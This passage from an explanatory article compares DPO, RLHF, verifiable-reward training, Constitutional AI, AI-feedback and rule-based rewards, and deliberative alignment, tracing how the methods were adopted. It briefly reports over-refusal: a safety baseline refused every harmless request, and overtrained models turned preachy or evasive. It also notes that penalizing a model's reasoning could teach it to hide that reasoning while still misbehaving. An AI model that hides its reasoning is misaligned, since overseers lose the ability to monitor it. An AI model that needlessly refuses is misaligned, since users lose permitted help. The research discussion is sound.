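If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF trains the policy on a faulty reward, while DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't train a separate reward model. If only the policy is too weak, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy the model can express. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the one with the highest reward. When both are too weak, the methods perform equally well if the two models can express exactly the same set of rewards. Otherwise, which method does better depends on the problem.

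Shi and colleagues checked the pattern with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they severely weakened the reward model. These runs used *online DPO*, in which the policy writes new replies during training and a separate judge, such as a reward model, evaluates them.

Either weakness could occur in a deployed model. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, so the reward model might have been the weak point. But the policy also has the harder task, because it builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice must account for everything that could follow. The reward model only scores the finished reply.

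Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can do when the policy is too weak. DPO in effect picks the reward function, among those the policy can express, whose predictions are closest to people's choices, weighting each pair of replies by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can't express the true reward, the result depends on which pairs the data happens to include.

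Their example has three possible replies, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each reply has probability one third and the average reward is 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually choose A, so DPO raises $\theta$ to make A more likely than C, but this also makes B, the best reply, less likely. With $\beta$ at 10, and ignoring the few other comparisons, $\theta$ settles at 0.1 and the average reward falls to 0.97. More data of the same kind would not prevent this fall. RLHF, with a reward model that can score all three replies correctly, moves $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raises the average reward to 1.02.

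A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, so we can't infer from it how far a model with billions of parameters would go wrong. But Gopalan and colleagues report that a corrected version of DPO consistently outperformed the original on real preference data, which suggests that the problem is not limited to toy examples.

#### How much data each method needs

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on limited data. They constructed a task with two-token replies in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error in recovering the reward is of order $d/n$. A separate reward model can reduce the error to order $k \log d / n$, because the fitting procedure can exploit the fact that most features are irrelevant. DPO lacks this advantage because a policy choosing its first token must account for the second, and that calculation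 mixes the relevant features with all the others.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 features matter and there are a million comparisons. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 0.001 and the reward model's is about 0.00035. The assumed 5% share is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a measurement of 4.2% to 7.5% for a fine-tuned reward model. At that sparsity, the reward model has a useful but modest advantage, with an error about a third as large as DPO's.

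The result also depends on how developers fit the reward model. The low error requires a procedure restricted to $k$ features, which is slow to compute. For a faster procedure, the paper guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is about 0.019 in this example, worse than DPO's. So the theorem shows that two-stage learning can need less data, but not that ordinary reward-model training does. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary training. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a conventionally trained reward model recovered preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer.

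Evidence from larger models is mixed. Lambert cites several controlled comparisons in which reinforcement learning methods slightly outperformed DPO. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found that DPO performed better. The differences are small enough that developers often choose between the methods based on cost.

### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger challenge in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the reference model is good enough, and that otherwise the objectives are "fundamentally different".

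Their condition concerns the log-ratio $\delta$, the logarithm of the preferred reply's probability divided by the other reply's. It is positive when a model favours the reply that people prefer. From the formula for the optimal policy,

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward between the two replies. Yang and colleagues require $\delta^*$ to be above zero for every pair in the data.

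Suppose the reference model has a log-ratio of −3, which makes the preferred reply about a twentieth as likely as the other, and the reward difference is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimal log-ratio is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. RLHF's ideal policy still favours the other reply, because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the penalty is weaker and the optimal log-ratio is −3 + 1/0.25 = +1, so the policy favours the preferred reply. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF agree in the second case but differ in the first.

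That is easy to check. A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better reply 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. If the data contains both outcomes in those proportions, DPO's loss for the pair is lowest where

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\delta + 3)\big) = 0.73$$

which means $\beta(\delta + 3) = 1$. The solution is −1 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and +1 when $\beta$ is 0.25. These are exactly RLHF's optima, and the sign makes no difference.

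Yang and colleagues reach a different answer because their two proofs use different labels. The proof that the methods agree when the condition holds uses the true choice probabilities, while the proof that they disagree when it fails counts only comparisons that the preferred reply won. With such one-sided labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as $\delta$ rises, so it has no finite optimum and the policy moves away from RLHF's solution indefinitely. But this also happens at $\beta = 0.25$, where their condition holds. In an appendix, they concede that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$.

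The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether the labels reflect how often people would choose each reply, and the quality of the reference model is secondary. One-sided labels would also cause problems for RLHF if its reward model fitted them perfectly, because the gap between the two replies' scores would grow without limit. In practice, developers stop training the reward model before that happens. In *SLiC-HF*, for instance, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the version of their reward model that was most accurate on held-out comparisons. The policy is then trained on a finite reward, and the KL penalty still restrains it. DPO has no such break between fitting the choices and changing the policy, because it fits the choices by changing the policy directly.

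Most preference datasets record a single choice for each pair, so a reply that people would pick 55% of the time looks the same as one they would pick every time. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) cites Azar et al. for the point that DPO overfits the data and ignores the KL penalty when preferences are nearly certain. Azar et al. proposed a different loss that has a fixed target margin instead of an ever larger one.

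Another remedy is to supply the missing probabilities. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on an open vision-language model, describes a reward model trained to compare two replies and estimate the chance that each would win. Both outcomes then enter the DPO loss, weighted by their estimated chances. A pair rated 55 to 45 has a finite target, a change of about $0.2/\beta$ in the log-ratio, whereas an ordinary label would push the log-ratio further. If the estimates are accurate, this restores the assumption on which the equivalence depends.

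Yang and colleagues still have a practical point. When they started from deliberately misaligned reference models, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their corrected method. However, the experiment compared DPO with the correction, not with RLHF. A poor reference model combined with a strong penalty would hurt RLHF too, as the case with an optimum of −1 shows.

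### How developers have used DPO

SLiC-HF, a method from Google researchers that also trains a language model on comparisons without reinforcement learning, came out slightly before DPO in May 2023. Lambert attributes its failure to catch on to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classes the two as concurrent. The order makes no difference to a lag measured in months.

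SLiC-HF is more useful as a contrast. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)$$

The first term raises the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the other's until the gap reaches a margin $m$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the policy close to its starting point by rewarding it for reproducing a known good reply. On its own, the first term has the same target whether people prefer a reply 55% or 95% of the time, whereas RLHF's optimum separates the replies further when the preference is stronger. SLiC-HF therefore removes the same components as DPO but does not preserve RLHF's optimum.

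SLiC-HF still worked well. Human raters preferred summaries from its 770-million-parameter model to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time, although its training relied on an 11-billion-parameter model to rank summaries. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons without a ranking model, the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off.

DPO took a few months to become practical, partly because, as Lambert recounts, it needed surprisingly low learning rates. The breakthrough came in October 2023 with *Zephyr*, by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They started from the open model Mistral 7B and used 64,000 prompts, each with four replies that GPT-4 had already scored. For each prompt, they paired the best-scoring reply with one of the others at random. Training took two to four hours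 on 16 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and had been trained with RLHF, scored 6.86.

Zephyr is a poor test case for DPO's relation to RLHF because it replaced both the training procedure and the human judges, using GPT-4 as the judge, and so kept none of RLHF's three parts. But Tunstall and colleagues published the model's weights, so anyone who counts an open research model as released to users would date DPO's adoption from Zephyr rather than Llama 3.

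Llama 3 is a clearer case, and its training was closer to RLHF than the name DPO suggests. Meta collected human comparisons in rounds, using the best models from earlier rounds to write the replies, so the data stayed fairly close to what the current policy would produce. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose DPO over PPO because it needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta still trained a reward model, used it to select the best of several sampled replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. The July 2024 recipe therefore included two of RLHF's three parts and lacked only the reinforcement learning.

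Not everyone shares Lambert's view that Llama 3 is an RLHF model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, contrasts Llama 3, which uses DPO, with other model families "that employ RLHF". Shi and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not view DPO as a form of RLHF, though some people do.

Later open models have mostly kept DPO as one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, names supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main methods in modern recipes. The Allen Institute for AI used all three, in that order, for *Tulu 3* (2024) and then for its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that further supervised training on the preferred replies alone made the model worse at every task measured, whereas DPO on pairs containing the same replies improved it. Reinforcement learning also gave better results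 when it started from the DPO model.

Other developers run DPO after reinforcement learning and use its online form. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a last stage in which the model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the results. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a similar final stage in which another language model judges the replies. Its 70-billion-parameter version first goes through ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

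These recipes bring back much of what the 2023 paper removed. The policy again generates the replies it is trained on, and Mistral's version again uses a reward model to score them. In a 2026 report, "DPO" can mean little more than the loss function. Someone who tracks the method by name will record steady use from 2023 onwards, even though the procedure has moved back towards RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

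The other stage in these recipes, which *Tulu 3* named *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, alters RLHF in nearly the opposite way. It keeps RLHF's second stage, reinforcement learning, but removes people's preferences. The model attempts a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. The model receives a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes successful attempts more likely.

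On paper the change looks tiny. The team behind *Tulu 3* took the RLHF objective, substituted a checking function $v(x,y)$ for the reward model, and trained with PPO as before:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, v(x,y) - \beta\, s_\pi(x,y) \,\big]$$

The second term is still the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Later versions moved further away. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits one of the extra networks that PPO needs. The policy makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and each attempt's score is compared with the group average. If four are right, those four become more likely and the other twelve less so. Training still included a KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Olmo 3 was trained without that penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*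 (2026).

### The four tests applied

| Test | DPO, as first published | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Fails: keeps only the human comparisons | Fails: keeps only the reinforcement learning |
| Objective | Passes, if the policy can represent the optimum and the labels reflect how often people choose each reply | Fails |
| Purpose | Passes | Fails |
| Descent | Passes | Passes, with other ancestors too |

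DPO clearly fails if adoption requires all three listed parts. The patent rule is fairer because it accepts a counterpart for a missing part, though every part must have one. The reward model's counterpart is DPO's implicit score, which also predicts people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula and can rate any reply. Reinforcement learning has no counterpart, because the algebra makes a separate search for high-scoring replies unnecessary. DPO is therefore not equivalent to RLHF under this rule. The substitution was not obvious either. The formula for the optimal policy was already in print when Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models in 2019, but more than three years passed before anyone published the cancellation that turns it into a training method.

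Unlike the offline version, online DPO works in broadly the same way as PPO when the policy writes replies, a reward model scores them, and DPO's loss adjusts their probabilities. Only the calculation of each adjustment differs. If the reward model was trained on human comparisons, online DPO is RLHF with a different optimizer. If a language model supplied the judgments, as in *Apertus 1.5*, the source of the feedback has also changed, and whether that still counts as adoption is a separate question.

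The original DPO passes the objective test as it is usually stated, with perfect training and no restriction on the policy. If the test instead assumes real networks and one-sided labels, the optimum moves, sometimes a long way. But that version of the test is too strict to use against DPO, because it would also count two RLHF runs with reward models of different sizes as different methods, since the reward model's limits move the optimum too.

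DPO easily passes the remaining two tests. Like RLHF, it addresses the problem of goals that people can recognize but cannot write down. It also descends from RLHF, since Rafailov and colleagues begin by reviewing the pipeline of Ziegler and colleagues and then derive DPO from its objective.

Training on checkable answers resembles RLHF more closely than DPO does in its code and formulas, but differs more in its outcome and purpose. Suppose two replies both solve a problem, one courteous and one rude. The checker gives them the same reward, so at the optimum of the penalized objective their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whereas RLHF would favour whichever reply people preferred. The purpose differs because training on checkable answers works only where the goal can be written as a rule, and RLHF was never needed for such goals.

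Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) descends only partly from RLHF. *Tulu 3* acknowledges the RLHF objective but also calls the method a simpler form of earlier work on improving models' reasoning and on learning from the results of running code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats it as an extension of RLHF, while *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 papers, *Tulu 3* and DeepSeekMath. For a study of adoption lag, 2024 is the better starting date, because descent from RLHF is the only test of adoption that the method passes. A developer who uses it has taken over RLHF's optimizer but not its central proposal, which was to learn the goal from people's judgments.

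## AI-feedback reward models: the same procedure with another source of judgment

DPO kept RLHF's human comparisons and changed the procedure around them. With AI feedback, developers fit a reward model to comparisons and train the policy against it, as in RLHF, but a language model makes some or all of the comparisons. The best-known version comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says that the method "improves upon, and partially replaces" RLHF. That wording leaves open whether a company that uses the method has adopted RLHF or replaced it.

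### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained with RLHF, using only people's judgments of which reply was more helpful. Such a model will help with almost anything, including crimes. To make it harmless as well, without collecting any human labels about harm, they wrote short principles in plain English, one of which favours the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. Anthropic calls these principles, together with a few worked examples, a constitution.

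Training begins with a supervised stage. The researchers give the helpful model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers tell the model to point out what is harmful or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then tell it to rewrite the reply, and it advises against hacking the network. They repeat this critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful replies that preserve its usefulness.

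In "critique and revision", large models did about as well when they revised a reply without criticizing it first, and many of their critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The reinforcement learning stage follows RLHF closely. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A *feedback model*, normally a language model with no training beyond pretraining, receives the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two replies, marked A and B. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each answer and calculate a label for the pair:

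$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

They fit the reward model to these labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Unlike a single human choice, an AI label records how strong the preference is. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 gave much worse results.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before answering. The model then nearly always favored one reply strongly, so the labels were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy became more extreme. They therefore restricted the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This caps the score gap at $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, whereas a label of 0.98 would correspond to a gap of 3.9.

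The last steps are ordinary RLHF. The researchers combined the AI's comparisons with human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the mixture, and trained the policy against it. People still made several of the judgments:

| Judgment | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful | People, in 135,296 comparisons |
| Which reply is less harmful | A language model, in 182,831 comparisons |
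| What counts as harmful | The researchers who wrote the principles |
| What is wrong with a draft reply | The helpful RLHF model |
| Whether the finished model is better | People |

Human judges therefore supplied 43% of the comparisons behind the reward model. They had also shaped the assistant that wrote the critiques.

### What happens when the judge changes

Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to two at once and picking the better reply at each step. Bai and colleagues turned 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Their 52-billion-parameter models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than models trained with human labels for both qualities, and lost little helpfulness. They were also almost never evasive, but training them for too long made them preachy, and some then answered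 most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The comparison was not quite fair to human feedback, because the human-feedback model was tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. Its human labels about harm came from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers had rewarded canned refusals. For the new tests, the researchers told evaluators to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. An advantage of the method is that rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting new labels, but the experiment can't show that a language model is a better judge of harm than a person.

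Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more controlled test at Google. They trained models by the same procedure on the same datasets, changing only whether the preference labels came from people or from a large version of the company's PaLM 2 language model. The PaLM 2 labeler tended to favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, so they had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning.

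| Human evaluation | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the baseline, summarization | – | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred to the baseline, helpful dialogue | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summarization and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two kinds of model directly had no clear preference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summarization, even a labeler the same size as the policy produced a model that evaluators preferred to the baseline 68% of the time. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

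Developers could therefore change the judge and get a model of about the same quality for summaries and helpful replies, but the two judges led to noticeably different models on harmlessness.

### Whether the human judge is essential to RLHF

People who regard AI feedback as RLHF can point to the procedure. Bai and colleagues say that once the labels exist, the rest of their pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF", and they describe the whole project as an extension of RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun also class AI feedback as an extension. In their account, developers replace the probability that a person prefers one reply with a language model's estimate, and the main statistical question is how good that estimate is. RLHF also already used a machine, the reward model, for most of the judging.

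The opposing argument is that RLHF infers a goal people cannot write down from the choices they make, whereas in Constitutional AI someone writes the goal down and a language model works out the choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) lists constitutional methods separately from RLHF and DPO because they state their principles explicitly. It also shows how little a choice reveals about the reason for it. In an example from a public dataset, a user complains about having "a flurk in my glooben", and two polite replies ask what that means. The annotator preferred the longer reply and explained in writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive, but the choice alone could suggest that the annotator valued detail.

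The two sides have different forms of AI feedback in mind. Lee and colleagues rated their labeler by how often it agreed with people, which makes it a cheaper way to measure the same human preferences. Bai and colleagues wanted a judge that would differ from their crowdworkers on one important point, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

The *components* test separates two methods that share the name "AI feedback". Constitutional AI passes because it keeps all three of RLHF's parts and only adds AI comparisons to the human ones, while Lee and colleagues' version fails because no human comparisons remain. That version would do better under the patent rule, since a model's choice is a plausible counterpart to a person's. But the substitution was hardly obvious in 2017. It depends on language models that can recognize harm, an ability that Bai and colleagues found improves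 significantly as models become more capable.

For the *objective* test, the answer depends on whether the labels count as part of the data or part of the method. RLHF and AI feedback have the same optimum if they use identical labels, but that comparison leaves out the source of the labels, which is the only thing that changed. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same pairs of replies and lets each judge label them. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds for a pair by the judge's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose people prefer reply A 60% of the time, the AI judge prefers it 80% of the time, and the reference model gives both replies equal probability. With $\beta$ at 0.5, human feedback leads to odds of $1.5^2 = 2.25$, or a 69% probability of A if these are the only replies. AI feedback leads to odds of $4^2 = 16$, or 94%, so judges who favour the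 same reply can still produce quite different policies.

Constitutional AI passes the *purpose* test, though less clearly than DPO. Its principles are written in plain English, not as a formula, so something has to recognize which replies satisfy them. It certainly passes the *descent* test, since the work begins with an RLHF model and reuses most of RLHF's pipeline.

A company that uses Constitutional AI as published has therefore adopted RLHF, with a large amount of re-invention. AI judgment of harm is a new proposal from December 2022. Training with no human comparisons is better treated as a separate method, because the intermediate description of RLHF excludes it. The title of the 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, supports that reading.

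### Three proposals for helping human judges

Constitutional AI may have a second source in three proposals that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2018 for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. All three use AI to help a human supervisor.

Debate came first, in May. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gives the most true and useful information. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's experiment, the judge was a classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

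*Iterated amplification* followed in October. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, which makes its copies better assistants for the next round. The person has to stay involved because nothing else in the system defines a good answer. The experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

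A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described *recursive reward modelling*, in which an agent trained on a simpler task helps the user evaluate a more capable agent. For instance, a user training an agent to write novels might judge each novel with help from an assistant that summarizes the plot and checks the grammar. The user's judgments then train the reward model. Leike and colleagues present this as an instance of iterated amplification.

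### How much Constitutional AI owes to them

Bai and colleagues mention debate and amplification once, in a sentence about earlier discussion of scaling supervision, and do not cite recursive reward modelling. But the first motivation they list is to study how AI can help supervise other AI, and they call their approach an extreme form of scaled supervision. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Constitutional AI* as well as the 2018 debate and amplification papers, and Bai and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote both 2018 papers, for discussions.

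So they certainly knew these ideas. The descent test also depends on whether they would have arrived at their method without those ideas, and the published evidence doesn't show that they needed anything beyond RLHF and a language model good enough to answer multiple-choice questions about harm.

The components differ more clearly. Constitutional AI has no opposing debaters and no person who divides a problem into parts. It also has AI judge harm in a person's place, whereas in the 2018 proposals AI helps the person judge. Irving and colleagues allowed a trained model to stand in for the human judge when human time was too expensive, but they wanted it to predict what people would decide, whereas Bai and colleagues did not train their feedback model on human verdicts about harm.

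Oddly, the closest match is recursive reward modelling, which Bai and colleagues don't cite. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, a helpful model already trained by RLHF judges replies that will train the next model. That looks like one round of recursive reward modelling with the user removed. But Leike and colleagues introduced the recursion to improve the user's ability to give feedback, so removing the user seems too large a change to call this partial adoption. Bai and colleagues also didn't need help with tasks beyond human judgment, since crowdworkers had already been labelling harm and later evaluated the results.

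| Test | Constitutional AI compared with RLHF | Constitutional AI compared with the 2018 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Passes | Fails: AI replaces the judge of harm instead of assisting one |
| Objective | Passes for helpfulness; for harmlessness, only if the AI judge agrees with people | Fails |
| Purpose | Passes | Passes in part: the same long-term aim, but on a task people could already judge |
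| Descent | Passes | Influence likely, dependence not shown |

Constitutional AI is best described as sharing a motivation with debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Those proposals gave reasons to let AI take part in supervision, and Constitutional AI does this for the same reasons but with a different procedure.

### Two parents and two lags

Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional AI* (2022) is dated 15 December 2022. Three months later, on 14 March 2023, the company opened its assistant to the public, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023). A few partner companies, including Notion and Quora, had already tested it for some months in a closed trial. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the same two training stages as the paper and adds that the model received no human data on harmlessness. Documentation for the first Claude is otherwise thin.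 Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about alignment, found nothing beyond the Constitutional AI paper and an earlier Anthropic paper on RLHF. If Anthropic trained that first release as the paper describes, its arrival gives a different lag for each possible starting point:

| Starting point | Date | Time until Claude's release |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | 5 years 9 months |
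| Debate | May 2018 | 4 years 10 months |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | 4 years 5 months |
| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | 4 years 4 months |
| Constitutional AI itself | December 2022 | 3 months |

An analyst who accepts two parent ideas should record a separate lag for each. An average of 5 years 9 months and 4 years 5 months would describe neither idea. Both lags end with Claude's release, so entering them in a dataset as if they were independent would count that release twice.

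The weaker of the two family connections has the greater effect on the data. OpenAI had already released models trained with RLHF in 2022, so Claude doesn't change how long RLHF took to reach its first users. But Claude might be the first deployment of the three 2018 proposals. An analyst who treats that link as adoption records a lag of four to five years, while one who treats it as shared motivation records that none of the three had reached users through Claude. Since the link is only a shared motivation, the lags of four to five years should be left out.

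### Rules and rubrics in released models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, and it was also trained partly on a language model's judgments. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes *rule-based reward models*, copies of GPT-4 that classify a reply according to a rubric written by people. A rubric might have four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style such as rambling, a reply with disallowed content, or a safe answer. During RLHF, the policy received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

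OpenAI probably reached this method separately from Anthropic. Its report relates the technique to work by Perez et al. and to Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot whose developers had people check replies against written rules, but does not mention Constitutional AI there. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge a resemblance to Sparrow, so the two companies may have developed the same earlier idea in different directions. The missing citation is weak evidence of independence, but the methods also differ. GPT-4's classifiers grade one reply at a time and add to its reward directly, whereas Anthropic's feedback model compares two replies to produce training data for a reward model.

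OpenAI published a fuller account the following year. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology." A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. The total reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

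where $r$ is an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons about helpfulness. The features also include estimates of whether the reply as a whole is ideal, mediocre or unacceptable. The weights $w_i$ come from a fitting procedure that penalizes any pair in which the better reply does not score at least one point higher than the worse. There are only about twenty weights for each type of request, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

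The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. In a blind evaluation by members of the team, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of the harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels was never unsafe but answered only 85% of the harmless requests. An early version of that baseline had refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because its training data contained too few examples of people marking down needless refusals. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest.

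By 2024, OpenAI's researchers clearly knew Anthropic's work. Mu and colleagues call Constitutional AI the most prominent use of AI feedback and criticize it for leaving the model too much discretion over what counts as harmful. That does not make their method a descendant of Constitutional AI, because OpenAI had been using a form of it since before the 2024 paper. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates its use to the launch of GPT-4. Dating the method from the 2024 paper gives a negative lag of at least one year, while dating it from the GPT-4 report gives a lag of zero, because OpenAI disclosed the method and the product together. Either way, GPT-4 counts as a case of RLHF, since the rules supplement a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

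Lee and colleagues had meanwhile removed the reward model. In their method, direct RLAIF, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives to each number and then rescaled. On summarization, evaluators preferred this method's summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on labels from an equally small judge. One explanation is that a trained reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

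Rubric-based rewards apply a similar approach to tasks that have no single checkable answer. The developer lists what a good reply should contain, and a language model grades the policy's attempts against the list. Lambert treats this as a later stage of AI feedback, which began with pairwise preferences and then spread to evaluation and rubric rewards. But the components of a rubric reward are closer to GPT-4's classifiers than to Constitutional AI, because it needs neither pairwise comparisons nor a reward model trained on them. They are closer still to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with a language model replacing the checking program. If a model also writes the rubric, people no longer decide even the criteria for a particular task, and the method keeps little of RLHF except the optimizer.

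Recent models combine these elements. The final stage of Apertus 1.5, for example, uses an AI judge with the DPO loss function. Using an AI judge does not show that its developers built on Constitutional AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both used one for a released model by March 2023. Chalkidis found that developers have become less open about how they collect feedback, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace where a method came from. Unless a citation or a developer's account names a specific source, it is safest to trace a rubric reward to the broader practice of using language models as judges, and any lag measured from December 2022 is a guess.

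## Deliberative alignment: a disputed claim to be a new method

In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the revisions and the feedback model's choices, but the policy learns only from the resulting replies and scores, so a model can go through the training without learning the constitution itself. In December 2024, OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method that trains a model to remember its rules and think about them before it answers. OpenAI used it on the o-series, reasoning models that write a *chain of thought* before they reply. Some readers soon described the method as Constitutional AI with a better model underneath. These readers and OpenAI disagree about whether the o1 models adopted an idea from 2022 or were the first use of a new one.

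### How OpenAI teaches a model its rules

Guan and colleagues blame many safety failures on two limits of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, even when a request was hard to judge, and they had to work out the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

OpenAI begins with a reasoning model it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The researchers give this model prompts from categories such as extremism or violence. They put the matching part of the safety specification in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. The model reasons about whether to comply and then replies. A judge model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and the researchers keep the best.

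The researchers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The saved reasoning still refers to the specification's rules, so the model has to learn their content to reproduce that reasoning.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts, the judge scores the answers against the specification, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety education organization BlueDot, the judge sees only the prompt and the final reply at this stage. Penalizing bad reasoning could teach the model to hide it and still behave badly.

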